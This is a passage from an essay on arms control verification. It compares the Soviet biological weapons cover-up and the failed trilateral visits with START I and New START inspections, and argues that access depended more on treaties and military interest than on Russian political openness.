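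The radar is the best evidence against his argument. American officials were sure of where it stood, which way it faced and that it broke the treaty while Soviet citizens had no right to know it existed, and they did not need Shevardnadze's confession. In the INF inspections, too, American officers could watch Soviet crews destroy missiles whether or not the Soviet public knew the details. How sure outsiders can be depends first on whether the treaty bans something they can see or inspect.

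Other activities have no outward sign. In one of his last interviews, quoted by Tsypkin, Sakharov worried about future weapons that were still in laboratories and that nobody outside knew about. A satellite can't photograph a research programme inside an ordinary building, and an inspector with no right to enter can't find it. In such cases outsiders may have to depend on a scientist, an official or a journalist inside the country who is free to speak.

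## The biological weapons programme that stayed secret through glasnost

Sakharov was right to worry about weapons hidden in laboratories. When he gave that interview, the Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme that broke a treaty it had signed. In late October 1989, about when Shevardnadze told the parliament about the radar, the director of one of the programme's institutes defected to Britain. Shevardnadze and his colleagues spent much of the following year working out how to keep the programme secret. Unlike the radar, a single illegal building that American satellites had already photographed, the programme covered dozens of sites, many of them disguised as civilian laboratories.

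### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may keep dangerous bacteria to develop a vaccine but not to fill bombs. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) called peaceful and military disease research "virtually indistinguishable", since scientists in both fields need to know how virulent a microbe is and how people become immune to it.

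The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and does not oblige its members to declare their laboratories. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. VEREX, a group of government experts set up to study whether compliance could be checked scientifically, did not begin work until 1992.

### A weapons programme inside civilian science

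*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the programme to a secret decree of 1928, the same year Soviet diplomats proposed international inspection of arms plants. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. Within about three years, the Soviet leadership had decided to build a new, much larger Soviet programme that would use genetic engineering. The papers on that decision are still secret, so Zilinskas relies mainly on scientists who defected or later told their stories. He thinks Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind their Western colleagues, promoted the military uses of genetic engineering to get government support for it.

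The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, divided among three ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Soviet government set up in 1973. Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik*, Wright's (2001) obituary of the defector. A small directorate of the General Staff ran the military side of the programme, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the most important decisions. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* concludes that the weapons could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so their targets must have been in and around Europe.

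American agencies may have made Soviet suspicions worse. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* describes a deception in which a double agent told Soviet intelligence, after Nixon's announcement, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the agent's messages stopped by the middle of that year. The convention that followed gave Soviet leaders no way to check that the American programme had ended.

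### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed scores of people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat that private farmers had illegally sold from diseased cattle. The story was plausible because anthrax spores survive in soil, and contaminated feed had caused small outbreaks on American farms.

When rumours of an accident reached the West, American analysts went back through satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military installation in the city, and signs of a visit by Ustinov, the defence minister, according to the National Security Archive. In 1980 the Carter administration publicly blamed a lethal biological agent, and the Reagan administration made the outbreak the main basis for its yearly charge that the Soviet Union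 was breaking the convention. But analysts could tell from the images only that the army had reacted to something near the base, not what had happened inside it.

Some American scientists found the evidence weak. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, Einsel (1988) told the CIA's deputy director that the National Academy of Sciences had held a public meeting on the outbreak in April 1988 and that Johns Hopkins and Harvard planned more. A statement printed with *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, an article by the biologist Matthew Meselson, called for an objective review and urged the American and Soviet governments to open their declared biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists. Such visits might have built trust, but they would not have included laboratories the Soviet government had not declared.

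The decisive evidence came from the city itself. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), an article in *Science*, mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. This line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Spores escaping from one building would drift downwind, whereas bad meat would have made people ill wherever the sellers' customers lived. The researchers needed the victims' home and work addresses, which satellites could not provide.

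### What the Soviet leaders knew

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. A delegation from the American National Academy of Sciences had visited a military medical institute in Leningrad earlier the same month, during talks on controlling biological weapons. Pasechnik told the British about a network of secret laboratories, and the British passed his information to the Americans.

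*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes Kremlin papers collected by Katayev, the official who had privately identified the radar violation in 1986. In December 1989 the drafter of an internal note wrote that people at home and abroad were asking about Sverdlovsk. Senior officials had discussed the questions and decided to keep blaming natural causes.

On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling Western governments that the accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information about biological weapons with the United States. Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later. He denied that there had been an accident at the military site, and wrote that an exchange would contradict all Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The next day Karpov, who had negotiated with the Americans over the radar, withdrew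 what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and a colleague complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" such information.

The American and British ambassadors delivered a private protest on 14 May. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote Gorbachev a letter about the programme at Gorbachev's request. Hoffman finds the letter so selective that he concludes Soviet officials were lying to their president as well as to foreigners. The letter is the first clear evidence that Gorbachev knew any details, though he may have known more, and earlier. The Virtual Biosecurity Center dates the first discussions of the programme in the Politburo's papers, under the heading "Special Problems", to November 1986. By the time Gorbachev discussed the programme with Bush at Camp David on 2 June 1990, he knew enough to order a proper investigation.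 Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, write that he tried to end the programme but that the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

The officials who were hiding the biological programme also shaped Soviet policy on missiles. On 16 May 1990 the Politburo approved instructions for talks with Baker (CPSU Politburo, 1990). Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov and other officials had proposed them in a note dated 15 May, the same date as Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev. Baker then raised the biological programme privately with Shevardnadze, who said he didn't think it could be true but would check. On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons," reading from talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. In his memoirs Shevardnadze mentioned an unpleasant story that might have made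 Baker doubt his honesty, but declined to tell it.

The American and British governments kept the matter quiet too. Bush did not mention Pasechnik's revelations when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, and he signed START in July 1991 with the dispute unresolved. By contrast, the American government had said publicly that it would not sign a START treaty until the radar was gone.

### The visits of 1991 and the three-country arrangement

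In 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat. Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all the visits in the four countries. He writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) that the two sides had to negotiate everything from the length of each visit to the size of the team, which gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories.

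The experts visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk their hosts kept them out of some laboratories, claiming quarantine rules. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute the hosts said suspicious equipment was for agriculture or for grinding salt. The experts left more suspicious than they had arrived, but without conclusive proof. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part on the Soviet side, later defected and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the experts.

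Gorbachev's invitation had been unconditional, but Soviet officials soon asked for visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites and saw the remains of the programme that Nixon had ended. The team claimed that the United States was keeping the programme in reserve.

Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, contradicted the official account after the Soviet Union collapsed. In April 1992 *Izvestiya* reported that he had banned work on bacteriological weapons, and its headline concluded that "we were deceived" (the article is listed in CBW Events' bibliography *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*). In May he told another newspaper that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. He had been the Communist Party chief there in 1979, and said that the KGB had privately admitted the truth. He said he had stayed silent for so long because nobody had asked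 him. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) adds that in the previous year Russian newspapers had published about a dozen articles alleging a cover-up, and had raised questions about what Yeltsin knew.

In September 1992 the US, UK and Russian governments issued a joint statement that set up the new inspection arrangement. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia admitted it had continued to violate the convention until March of that year, and agreed to allow visits to non-military biological sites at any time. The three governments left a working group to arrange visits to military sites.

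The arrangement began badly. Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's former institute, and the Russians invited American and British observers. When the inquiry met in November, the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The investigators then reported that the institute was doing nothing improper. In January, The Spectator (1993) reported signs that people in the programme were disobeying Yeltsin's order to stop.

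American and British teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. They had to argue over what counted as one site, because at Berdsk and Omutninsk other suspect organisations shared the grounds and the Russians treated them as legally separate. The Russians would open a neighbouring facility only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. The teams still found evidence of weapons-related work since 1975 at three of the four sites, including space for weapons-filling lines.

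Russian teams then visited two Pfizer sites in the United States, an American government laboratory for animal diseases, and a British vaccine company. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened.

Russian negotiators would not agree to visits to military sites and accepted only limited rules for other visits, including a two-day maximum. Their account of the old programme, delivered in October 1994, fell far short of what the Americans and British had expected. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996, which went unanswered. Kelly blames the collapse largely on Russian secrecy. He also faults all three governments for losing the will to continue, at a time when the Americans and British had other disputes with Russia that looked easier to settle.

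### Why openness about missiles did not spread

Satellite images put less pressure on Soviet leaders to admit to the laboratories than to the radar, because a weapons laboratory looks much like any other from above. The images became useful for planning visits mainly after defectors had explained what went on inside the buildings.

Biological weapons work is also hard to separate from civilian industry. Vaynman, who studied the transparency-security trade-off with Coe, later examined 24 military technologies with the political scientist Tristan Volpe. They argue that whether states can agree to limit a technology depends partly on how easily outsiders can distinguish its military from its civilian uses, which determines how closely they must look. It also depends on how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

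| Military and civilian versions | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970: agreement usually fails |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, which has no inspectors.

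A simple calculation shows why a visit to a laboratory proves so little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute is equally likely to be making weapons or vaccines. High-security laboratories exist at 90 per cent of weapons institutes and at 60 per cent of civilian institutes that study dangerous diseases. If inspectors find such a laboratory, the probability that the institute makes weapons becomes

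0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

so the discovery moves them only from 50 to 60 per cent. An INF inspector who found an SS-20 at a base that had supposedly given up its missiles would have been almost certain of a violation.

Dual-use technology explains how the Soviet Union could hide its programme, but it doesn't fully explain why officials lied. Coe and Vaynman's model shows why a state with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors, but the Soviet Union did have something to hide. Comparison with chemical weapons also makes the technology look less decisive. Chemical companies are widespread too, and the same plant can often serve peaceful or military purposes, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for declarations and inspections, with limits that companies had demanded to protect their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics matters too, and attribute the difference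 between chemical and biological arms control partly to the narrow role of chemical weapons in modern armies. But they say much the same about biological weapons, so widespread civilian use alone cannot rule out inspection.

Gorbachev also had less control over the biological weapons programme than over missiles. On missiles, he overrode his generals, and his foreign minister knew the subject and wanted an agreement. On biological weapons, his foreign minister joined the cover-up, and Gorbachev relied for information on an official responsible for the military industry. Yeltsin went further by banning the work and admitting the violation, but his orders did not open the military sites. This supports the view that a leader can open a closed state only as far as his subordinates obey him.

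Admitting to the biological programme would also have done Gorbachev more political damage than admitting to the Krasnoyarsk radar, and gained him less. By 1989 the radar was unfinished and stood in the way of START, and he could blame his predecessors for building it. The biological programme had continued under him, and the Soviet Union was one of the three countries with special responsibility for the Biological Weapons Convention. The INF Treaty had secured the removal of American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, but the United States had ended its own biological programme in 1969 and had no comparable weapons to give up in return.

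### Was glasnost or the treaty at fault?

Under glasnost, INF inspectors could verify things that outsiders could not already see. They checked closed buildings and sealed canisters that were hidden from satellites. But Soviet officials, who confessed to a radar that the Americans had photographed, lied about biological laboratories that the Americans could not see into. Pasechnik had to leave the country before he could safely talk. Even deeper political change did not open the military laboratories to foreign inspectors. By 1992 Russia had an elected president and newspapers that were investigating Sverdlovsk, and Russians had learned far more about the old programme than they had under Gorbachev, but the inspectors still could not get in.

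The other explanation is that the convention did not provide for inspections. American and British experts had no declared list of sites and no right to enter any of them. They relied on defectors to tell them what to look for, and they had to bargain over each visit with officials who were hiding evidence. Kelly writes that cheating in secret is easy because the convention has no verification procedures. An inspection system could have forced the Soviet government to explain its laboratories long before 1991.

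The Soviet Union probably would not have accepted such a system in 1972, though, since it had just rejected on-site inspection in the strategic arms talks. The 1992 arrangement did provide for visits, but it failed anyway. Managed access had worked for missiles partly because inspectors could ignore any space too small to hold a missile stage. Biological samples fit in a refrigerator, so every locked room may matter. Kelly found that hosts who overused their right to close rooms made the visitors more suspicious, and he doubted that any existing procedure could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons.

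The United States opposed later attempts to add inspections. In July 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have provided for checks on compliance, and Kelly believes the drug companies' anger over the Pfizer visits contributed to the decision. That December, American diplomats tried to abolish the negotiating group less than two hours before a conference was due to end (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). Dando and Whitby (2025) still think the convention is unlikely to be strengthened quickly. They think it would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

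The programme stayed hidden for so long more because the Biological Weapons Convention was weak than because glasnost was limited. But inspectors looking for biological weapons depend far more than missile inspectors do on people inside the country who can tell them which buildings and explanations to doubt. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive. When a State Department report in August 2005 accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, the Foreign Ministry replied that Russia strictly observed the convention, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The convention gave neither government a way to prove its case, and Zilinskas reported in 2016 that the military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders.

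## START I and New START: inspection before and after Russia closed again

In 2016, when Russia's military biological institutes were still closed, American officers made 18 inspections of Russian nuclear forces under New START, at missile, submarine and bomber bases and their supporting sites. This 2010 treaty took much of its inspection system from START I, which Bush and Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991. American inspections of long-range weapons began when Russia was fairly free and continued for years as Vladimir Putin's government closed the country. If deep verification depends on political openness, the inspections should have shrunk during that time.

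### What START I added to the INF inspections

Unlike the INF Treaty, START I limited missiles without abolishing them, so finding one at a base did not prove a violation. Inspectors had to check whether there were more missiles than the host had declared, and whether any carried more warheads than the treaty allowed for its type.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes the twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition the treaty provided for. Some, such as the baseline and close-out inspections, followed INF practice. At the exhibitions, each side displayed an example of every type of missile, mobile launcher and bomber for the other to measure. After the baseline period, each side could make 15 inspections a year to check updated data or visit suspect sites, 10 to count warheads, and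 3 at places that had stopped handling treaty items, for a total of 28.

The suspect-site inspections were much narrower than the ones American negotiators had demanded and then dropped in 1987. Inspectors could look for secret assembly of mobile missiles, but only at facilities on an agreed list.

Mobile missiles are hard to count because their crews are trained to hide them. START I dealt with this mainly by bookkeeping. Monitors at the factory gates counted new missiles, each with its own identifying number, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of old ones. If a government declared 300 mobile missiles, sent 20 more out of the factory and destroyed 15, it should have had 305. A missile with an unlisted number would have been evidence of cheating. After an exercise that scattered launchers from their bases, the other side could pick up to 40 per cent of those bases at random and check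 that the launchers were back or accounted for.

The negotiators also had to protect the hosts from spies. Each side could list up to 400 inspectors and 300 factory monitors. The host could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but could reject an inspector only for something as serious as a criminal conviction, since inspectors stayed for less time and moved about less freely. The negotiators limited changes to the lists partly because the FBI had to check every Soviet name.

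Satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. START I avoided most of this problem by counting every missile of a type as if it carried the most warheads ever tested on that type, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. Fifty missiles of a type tested with ten warheads counted as 500 warheads, even if some carried six, so the total was an upper limit.

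The rule worked only if each side knew what had happened in the other's tests, which required telemetry. When a missile releases a warhead, it becomes lighter and its motion changes slightly. Its instruments record the change, so an analyst with the data can count the releases. START I barred both sides from encrypting this data, with a few exceptions, and required them to hand over recordings. American analysts had been intercepting Soviet telemetry for years, and the treaty also gave them the tapes and help interpreting them.

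A government could still have tested a new missile with two warheads and loaded more on it later. For most new types the treaty therefore set a minimum count, which appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*:

n ≥ the whole number just below 0.4 × T / w

T is the weight the missile can deliver, as the treaty defines it, and w is the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it. (A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere.) If a missile could deliver 4,000 kilograms and its lightest reentry vehicle weighed 300, the result would be 5.3, so the missile would count as carrying at least five warheads, even if its owner had never tested it with more than two.

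### How inspectors count warheads they are not allowed to see

Both sides also wanted to check some missiles directly. But the shape of a reentry vehicle affects its accuracy, and the objects around it may include decoys to fool missile defences. The host therefore wanted to show inspectors how many reentry vehicles a missile carried and nothing else.

The procedure was most exact under New START. At a Russian base with 40 deployed missiles, for example, the escorts would first tell the American inspectors how many reentry vehicles were on each missile. The inspectors would then choose one missile. Out of their sight, a Russian crew would expose its front section and put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle. The inspectors would count the covered objects and compare the total with the number declared for that missile. If the Russians said that one of the objects was not a warhead, the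 inspectors could check it with a neutron detector, because a nuclear warhead gives off neutrons and a decoy should not.

The Americans learn how many warheads are on one missile, but very little about what the warheads look like. The host has to declare the number on each missile before the inspectors choose which one to check. If the inspectors chose first, the host could tell the truth about that missile and lie about the other 39.

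A sample this small can still deter large-scale cheating. If one missile in ten across the whole Russian force carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors chose at random, a single inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of finding one. New START allowed ten such inspections a year, which together would have a chance of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and two years of them would raise it to about 88 per cent. A government that overloaded only two or three missiles would probably escape, but it would gain almost nothing by it.

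START I required less of the host, who had to show only that the missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to its type. The two sides still disputed the method. The covers are an obvious source of trouble, since a large enough one could hide two warheads. *Close the Verification Gap* (Kimball, 2010) lists the inspection of reentry vehicles on certain Russian missiles among the most significant disputes under START I. The two governments resolved that dispute, according to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START.

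### How the inspections survived the Soviet Union

Gorbachev's government agreed to all the START I provisions described above, including the counting rules, the factory monitoring and the exchange of telemetry. It had already given the Americans figures for its forces as of 1 September 1990 and removed a large political obstacle by starting to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. Under a side agreement, each country had 240 days from the signing to hold its first exhibitions. That period ended in late March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

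Soviet long-range weapons were now in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In Lisbon in May 1992, the four governments took over the Soviet obligations under START I, and all except Russia promised to give up nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect on 5 December 1994, after Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. The baseline inspections ran from January to May 1995, more than three years after Gorbachev left office. According to Kimball, 70 places across the four countries were open to inspection.

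The Soviet government had accepted the inspections, but four successor states carried them out. Yeltsin's government had its own motive for doing so, because the Lisbon agreement left Russia as the only nuclear power among the four. Russian officials had no comparable incentive to open the military biological sites, and they refused to do so in the same years.

START I inspections continued until the treaty expired on 5 December 2009. By then Putin had led Russia, as president or prime minister, for ten years. Kimball cites the State Department's finding that Russia had kept to the treaty's central limits throughout its 15 years.

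### New START: fewer inspections, more exact counts

When the two governments began to discuss a replacement for START, Russia wanted a formal treaty with the same general structure, including detailed definitions and counting rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The George W. Bush administration preferred a much looser agreement that would count only declared warheads, with an annex to keep some of the monitoring. President Barack Obama then agreed to negotiate a full treaty. Officials on both sides wanted simpler and cheaper inspections that interfered less with military operations.

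Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president while Putin was prime minister, signed New START on 8 April 2010. It took effect on 5 February 2011.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers allowed | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads allowed | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Warheads counted on a missile | The number attributed to its type | The number actually on it |
| Inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
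| Sites to inspect on the former Soviet side | 70 | 35 |
| Telemetry | From nearly all test flights | From up to five launches a year |
| Mobile missile factories | Permanent monitors at the gates | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |

Of the 18 inspections, ten were "Type One", at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two", at places such as storage sites and test ranges. Critics in Washington thought the new system was too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that only two of START I's verification provisions had survived more or less intact. Robert Gates, by now the defence secretary, replied that a Type One inspection checked both the missiles and the warheads, while START I had required a separate inspection for each. By that count, the 18 inspections equalled 28 under START I, and there were half as many sites to inspect.

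If the dependence claim is right, access should shrink as a state closes. New START offers some support, since the Americans lost their post at Votkinsk and most of the telemetry. But both losses have other explanations. The United States no longer built mobile missiles, so keeping the post would have meant that only Russia had foreigners living outside one of its factories. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Gates told the Senate that the Americans did not need telemetry to monitor the new limits. Its main use had been to determine how many warheads to attribute to each missile type, and New START no longer attributed warheads by type.

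Russia disclosed more about its warheads under Medvedev and Putin than the Soviet Union had agreed to under Gorbachev. Gorbachev's negotiators had accepted inspections to check that a missile carried no more than a maximum number of warheads. According to the Arms Control Association, Gottemoeller said in 2011 that the two sides were for the first time exchanging data on the actual number of reentry vehicles on their missiles. American inspectors could then check Russia's figures on a missile they chose.

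### Inspections in a closing Russia, 2011 to 2020

An American team arrived in Russia for the first New START inspection on 13 April 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). Russia then became much less open over the following years. A 2012 law forced organisations that took foreign money and engaged in politics to register as "foreign agents", and officials later extended it to journalists and then to individuals. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, and the United States imposed sanctions. In December 2021 Russian courts ordered the closure of Memorial, the country's best-known human rights organisation, founded during glasnost with Sakharov as its first chairman.

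None of this shows up in the number of inspections. The two sides had carried out 328 by the time the pandemic stopped them in 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. They had also exchanged 19,852 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. If each side had made all 18 of its inspections every year from 2011 to 2019, the total would have been 324. SIPRI reports that each made two more in 2020, which brings it to 328. Neither government appears to have given up an inspection in those nine years, including the year Russia seized Crimea.

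The inspections depended on a treaty being in force, but evidently not on a free press or an independent parliament in Russia. When START I expired, inspections stopped for 16 months, even though both governments wanted them to continue, and resumed only under New START.

### The banned missile and the end of the INF Treaty

Putin's government treated the INF Treaty very differently during the same years. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, but its ban on missiles was permanent. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, American officials raised a suspected violation with Russia as early as 2013. In July 2014, the State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty prohibited. Russia later deployed the missile.

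Russian officials denied the charge and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania, which they said could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 they invited foreign officers to see a missile canister near Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit. American officers stayed away, because nobody can tell how far a missile can fly by looking at its canister. The United States left the treaty that August.

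Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START, and counts the development of a banned missile as a detected violation. But American intelligence found this missile, at least 12 years after the last INF inspection. Inspectors confined to listed sites might have missed it even if inspections had continued. Any count of failures also leaves out undiscovered cheating.

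Russia broke the INF Treaty while admitting inspectors under New START. Military interest explains the difference better than closure does, because the same closed government made both choices. The American missiles that had made the INF Treaty worthwhile for Gorbachev were long gone by 2007, when Putin told visiting American ministers that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty while countries near it developed the same weapons. New START, by contrast, restrained an American force that Russia would have found expensive to match. The INF case tests the dependence claim only indirectly, because it concerns keeping a promise rather than admitting inspectors.

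### From the pause of 2020 to the suspension of 2023

In March 2020 the American and Russian governments agreed to pause New START inspections because of the pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off talks on future arms control. The two sides still released updated figures on their forces on 1 March, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

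That August the American government told Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection within days. Russia responded by barring inspectors from its sites. Its Foreign Ministry said that sanctions on flights and visas prevented Russian inspectors from reaching the United States, giving the Americans a one-sided advantage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia's Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* calls this explanation disingenuous, because the American government could make exceptions for treaty inspectors. It finds it more believable that the request for an immediate inspection prompted the ban, as Russia also said.

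In November Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission in Egypt. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia at first described the meeting as postponed, then refused to reschedule it because of American statements and actions on Ukraine. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, and a week later it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data in March and stopped sending notifications in June.

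Some notifications continued under older agreements from the Gorbachev years. The U.S. State Department (2023) said that it was still notifying Russia of missile launches and large exercises under agreements of 1988 and 1989, and Russia promised to keep giving notice of launches too. These agreements probably survived because a launch notice reveals little and lowers the risk that someone will mistake a test for an attack.

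Russia said it would stay within New START's limits. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum. Adding two more to existing missiles would have put it over the limit, and satellites could not have detected them under the nose cones. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024, but says it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

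American experts disagree about how much the loss of inspections matters. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a research group critical of the treaty, argues that if the United States could count warheads from a distance, it would never have struggled to get inspectors into the Soviet Union. Gottemoeller told ABC News that American intelligence can tell whether Russia is breaking its promises (WHEE, *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*). The State Department's findings suggest that both are partly right, because intelligence can rule out a large build-up but inspectors are needed to detect a small one.

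### Since the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he had not offered to readmit inspectors. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but Russian officials said they never received a formal answer. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one. His spokeswoman knew of no agreement to keep to the old limits in the meantime, according to *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026).

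Trump's officials had decided against extending New START for reasons that had little to do with inspections. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, says in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) that a treaty with Russia alone makes no sense while China's arsenal is growing, and that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refuses to join talks on a three-way treaty.

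Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that American and Russian negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates that week agreed that new talks should start quickly. In June, the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the United States would first have to change its policy towards Russia. Six months after the meeting, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that there was no dialogue at all. On 1 October Putin said he was ready to return to talks. Nearly three weeks later Ryabkov said there were still no talks, and Vedomosti (2026) reported that Russia had received no reply to its proposals.

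On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and did not mention a treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Kommersant quoted Ryabkov as saying he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, whether with the United States alone or with both the United States and China. The United States has not inspected a Russian nuclear base since early 2020.

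### Why access ended

The timing counts against domestic repression as the main cause of the end of inspections. Russia became steadily less free between 2012 and 2020, but the number of inspections did not fall. Russia then refused all inspections less than six months after it invaded Ukraine. Repression also increased sharply after the invasion, including prison sentences for "false information" about the army, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether the war or the new repression led to the refusal. But Russian officials cited sanctions and Ukraine as their reasons, and a law restricting what people say about the army seems unlikely to make generals more worried about American inspectors at missile bases.

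Ukrainian drones struck Engels, a Russian base for nuclear bombers, twice in December 2022. In a February 2023 speech, Putin accused Western countries of helping with such attacks and said it was absurd for them to then ask to inspect the same kind of base. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the war reduced how much Russia could safely reveal, because the inspectors' government was now helping an enemy that could strike the places they visited. One weakness of this explanation is that Russia barred the inspectors four months before the attacks on Engels, although the United States was already supplying Ukraine with weapons and intelligence by then.

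RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) recalls that Putin gave a different reason, saying that earlier treaties came from a climate of trust that no longer existed. This is only partly convincing. Governments send inspectors because they do not trust each other's declarations, and Reagan and Gorbachev began doing so during the Cold War. But a host does need some confidence that the inspecting country will not use what its inspectors see to attack it, and the war in Ukraine destroyed that confidence.

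Military interest in the limits changed much less. Russia repeatedly promised to stay within them, and in 2025 it offered to prolong them. Its government seems to have wanted the limits without the inspectors, which suits a closed state because it has less need to inspect an open one. Putin may also have been using access as a bargaining chip. Ryabkov's condition of June 2026 concerned American policy towards Russia in general, not how inspections work.

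The war therefore looks like the main reason inspections ended in 2022, and a dispute about China and shorter-range weapons explains much better than Russia's political closure why the United States let the treaty lapse in 2026. Inspectors had worked in a closed Russia for years, contrary to the dependence claim that they cannot work in a closed state. A defender of that claim can answer that a freer Russia might not have invaded Ukraine. That may be true, but it makes political openness a remote cause of peace rather than a requirement for inspection.

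### Did the habits of the open years keep inspection going?

A closed state may still have to open before it will first accept deep verification, with inspections then continuing out of routine after it closes again. The New START years do not refute this weaker form of the claim that verification depends on openness, because Russia inherited its inspections from Gorbachev.

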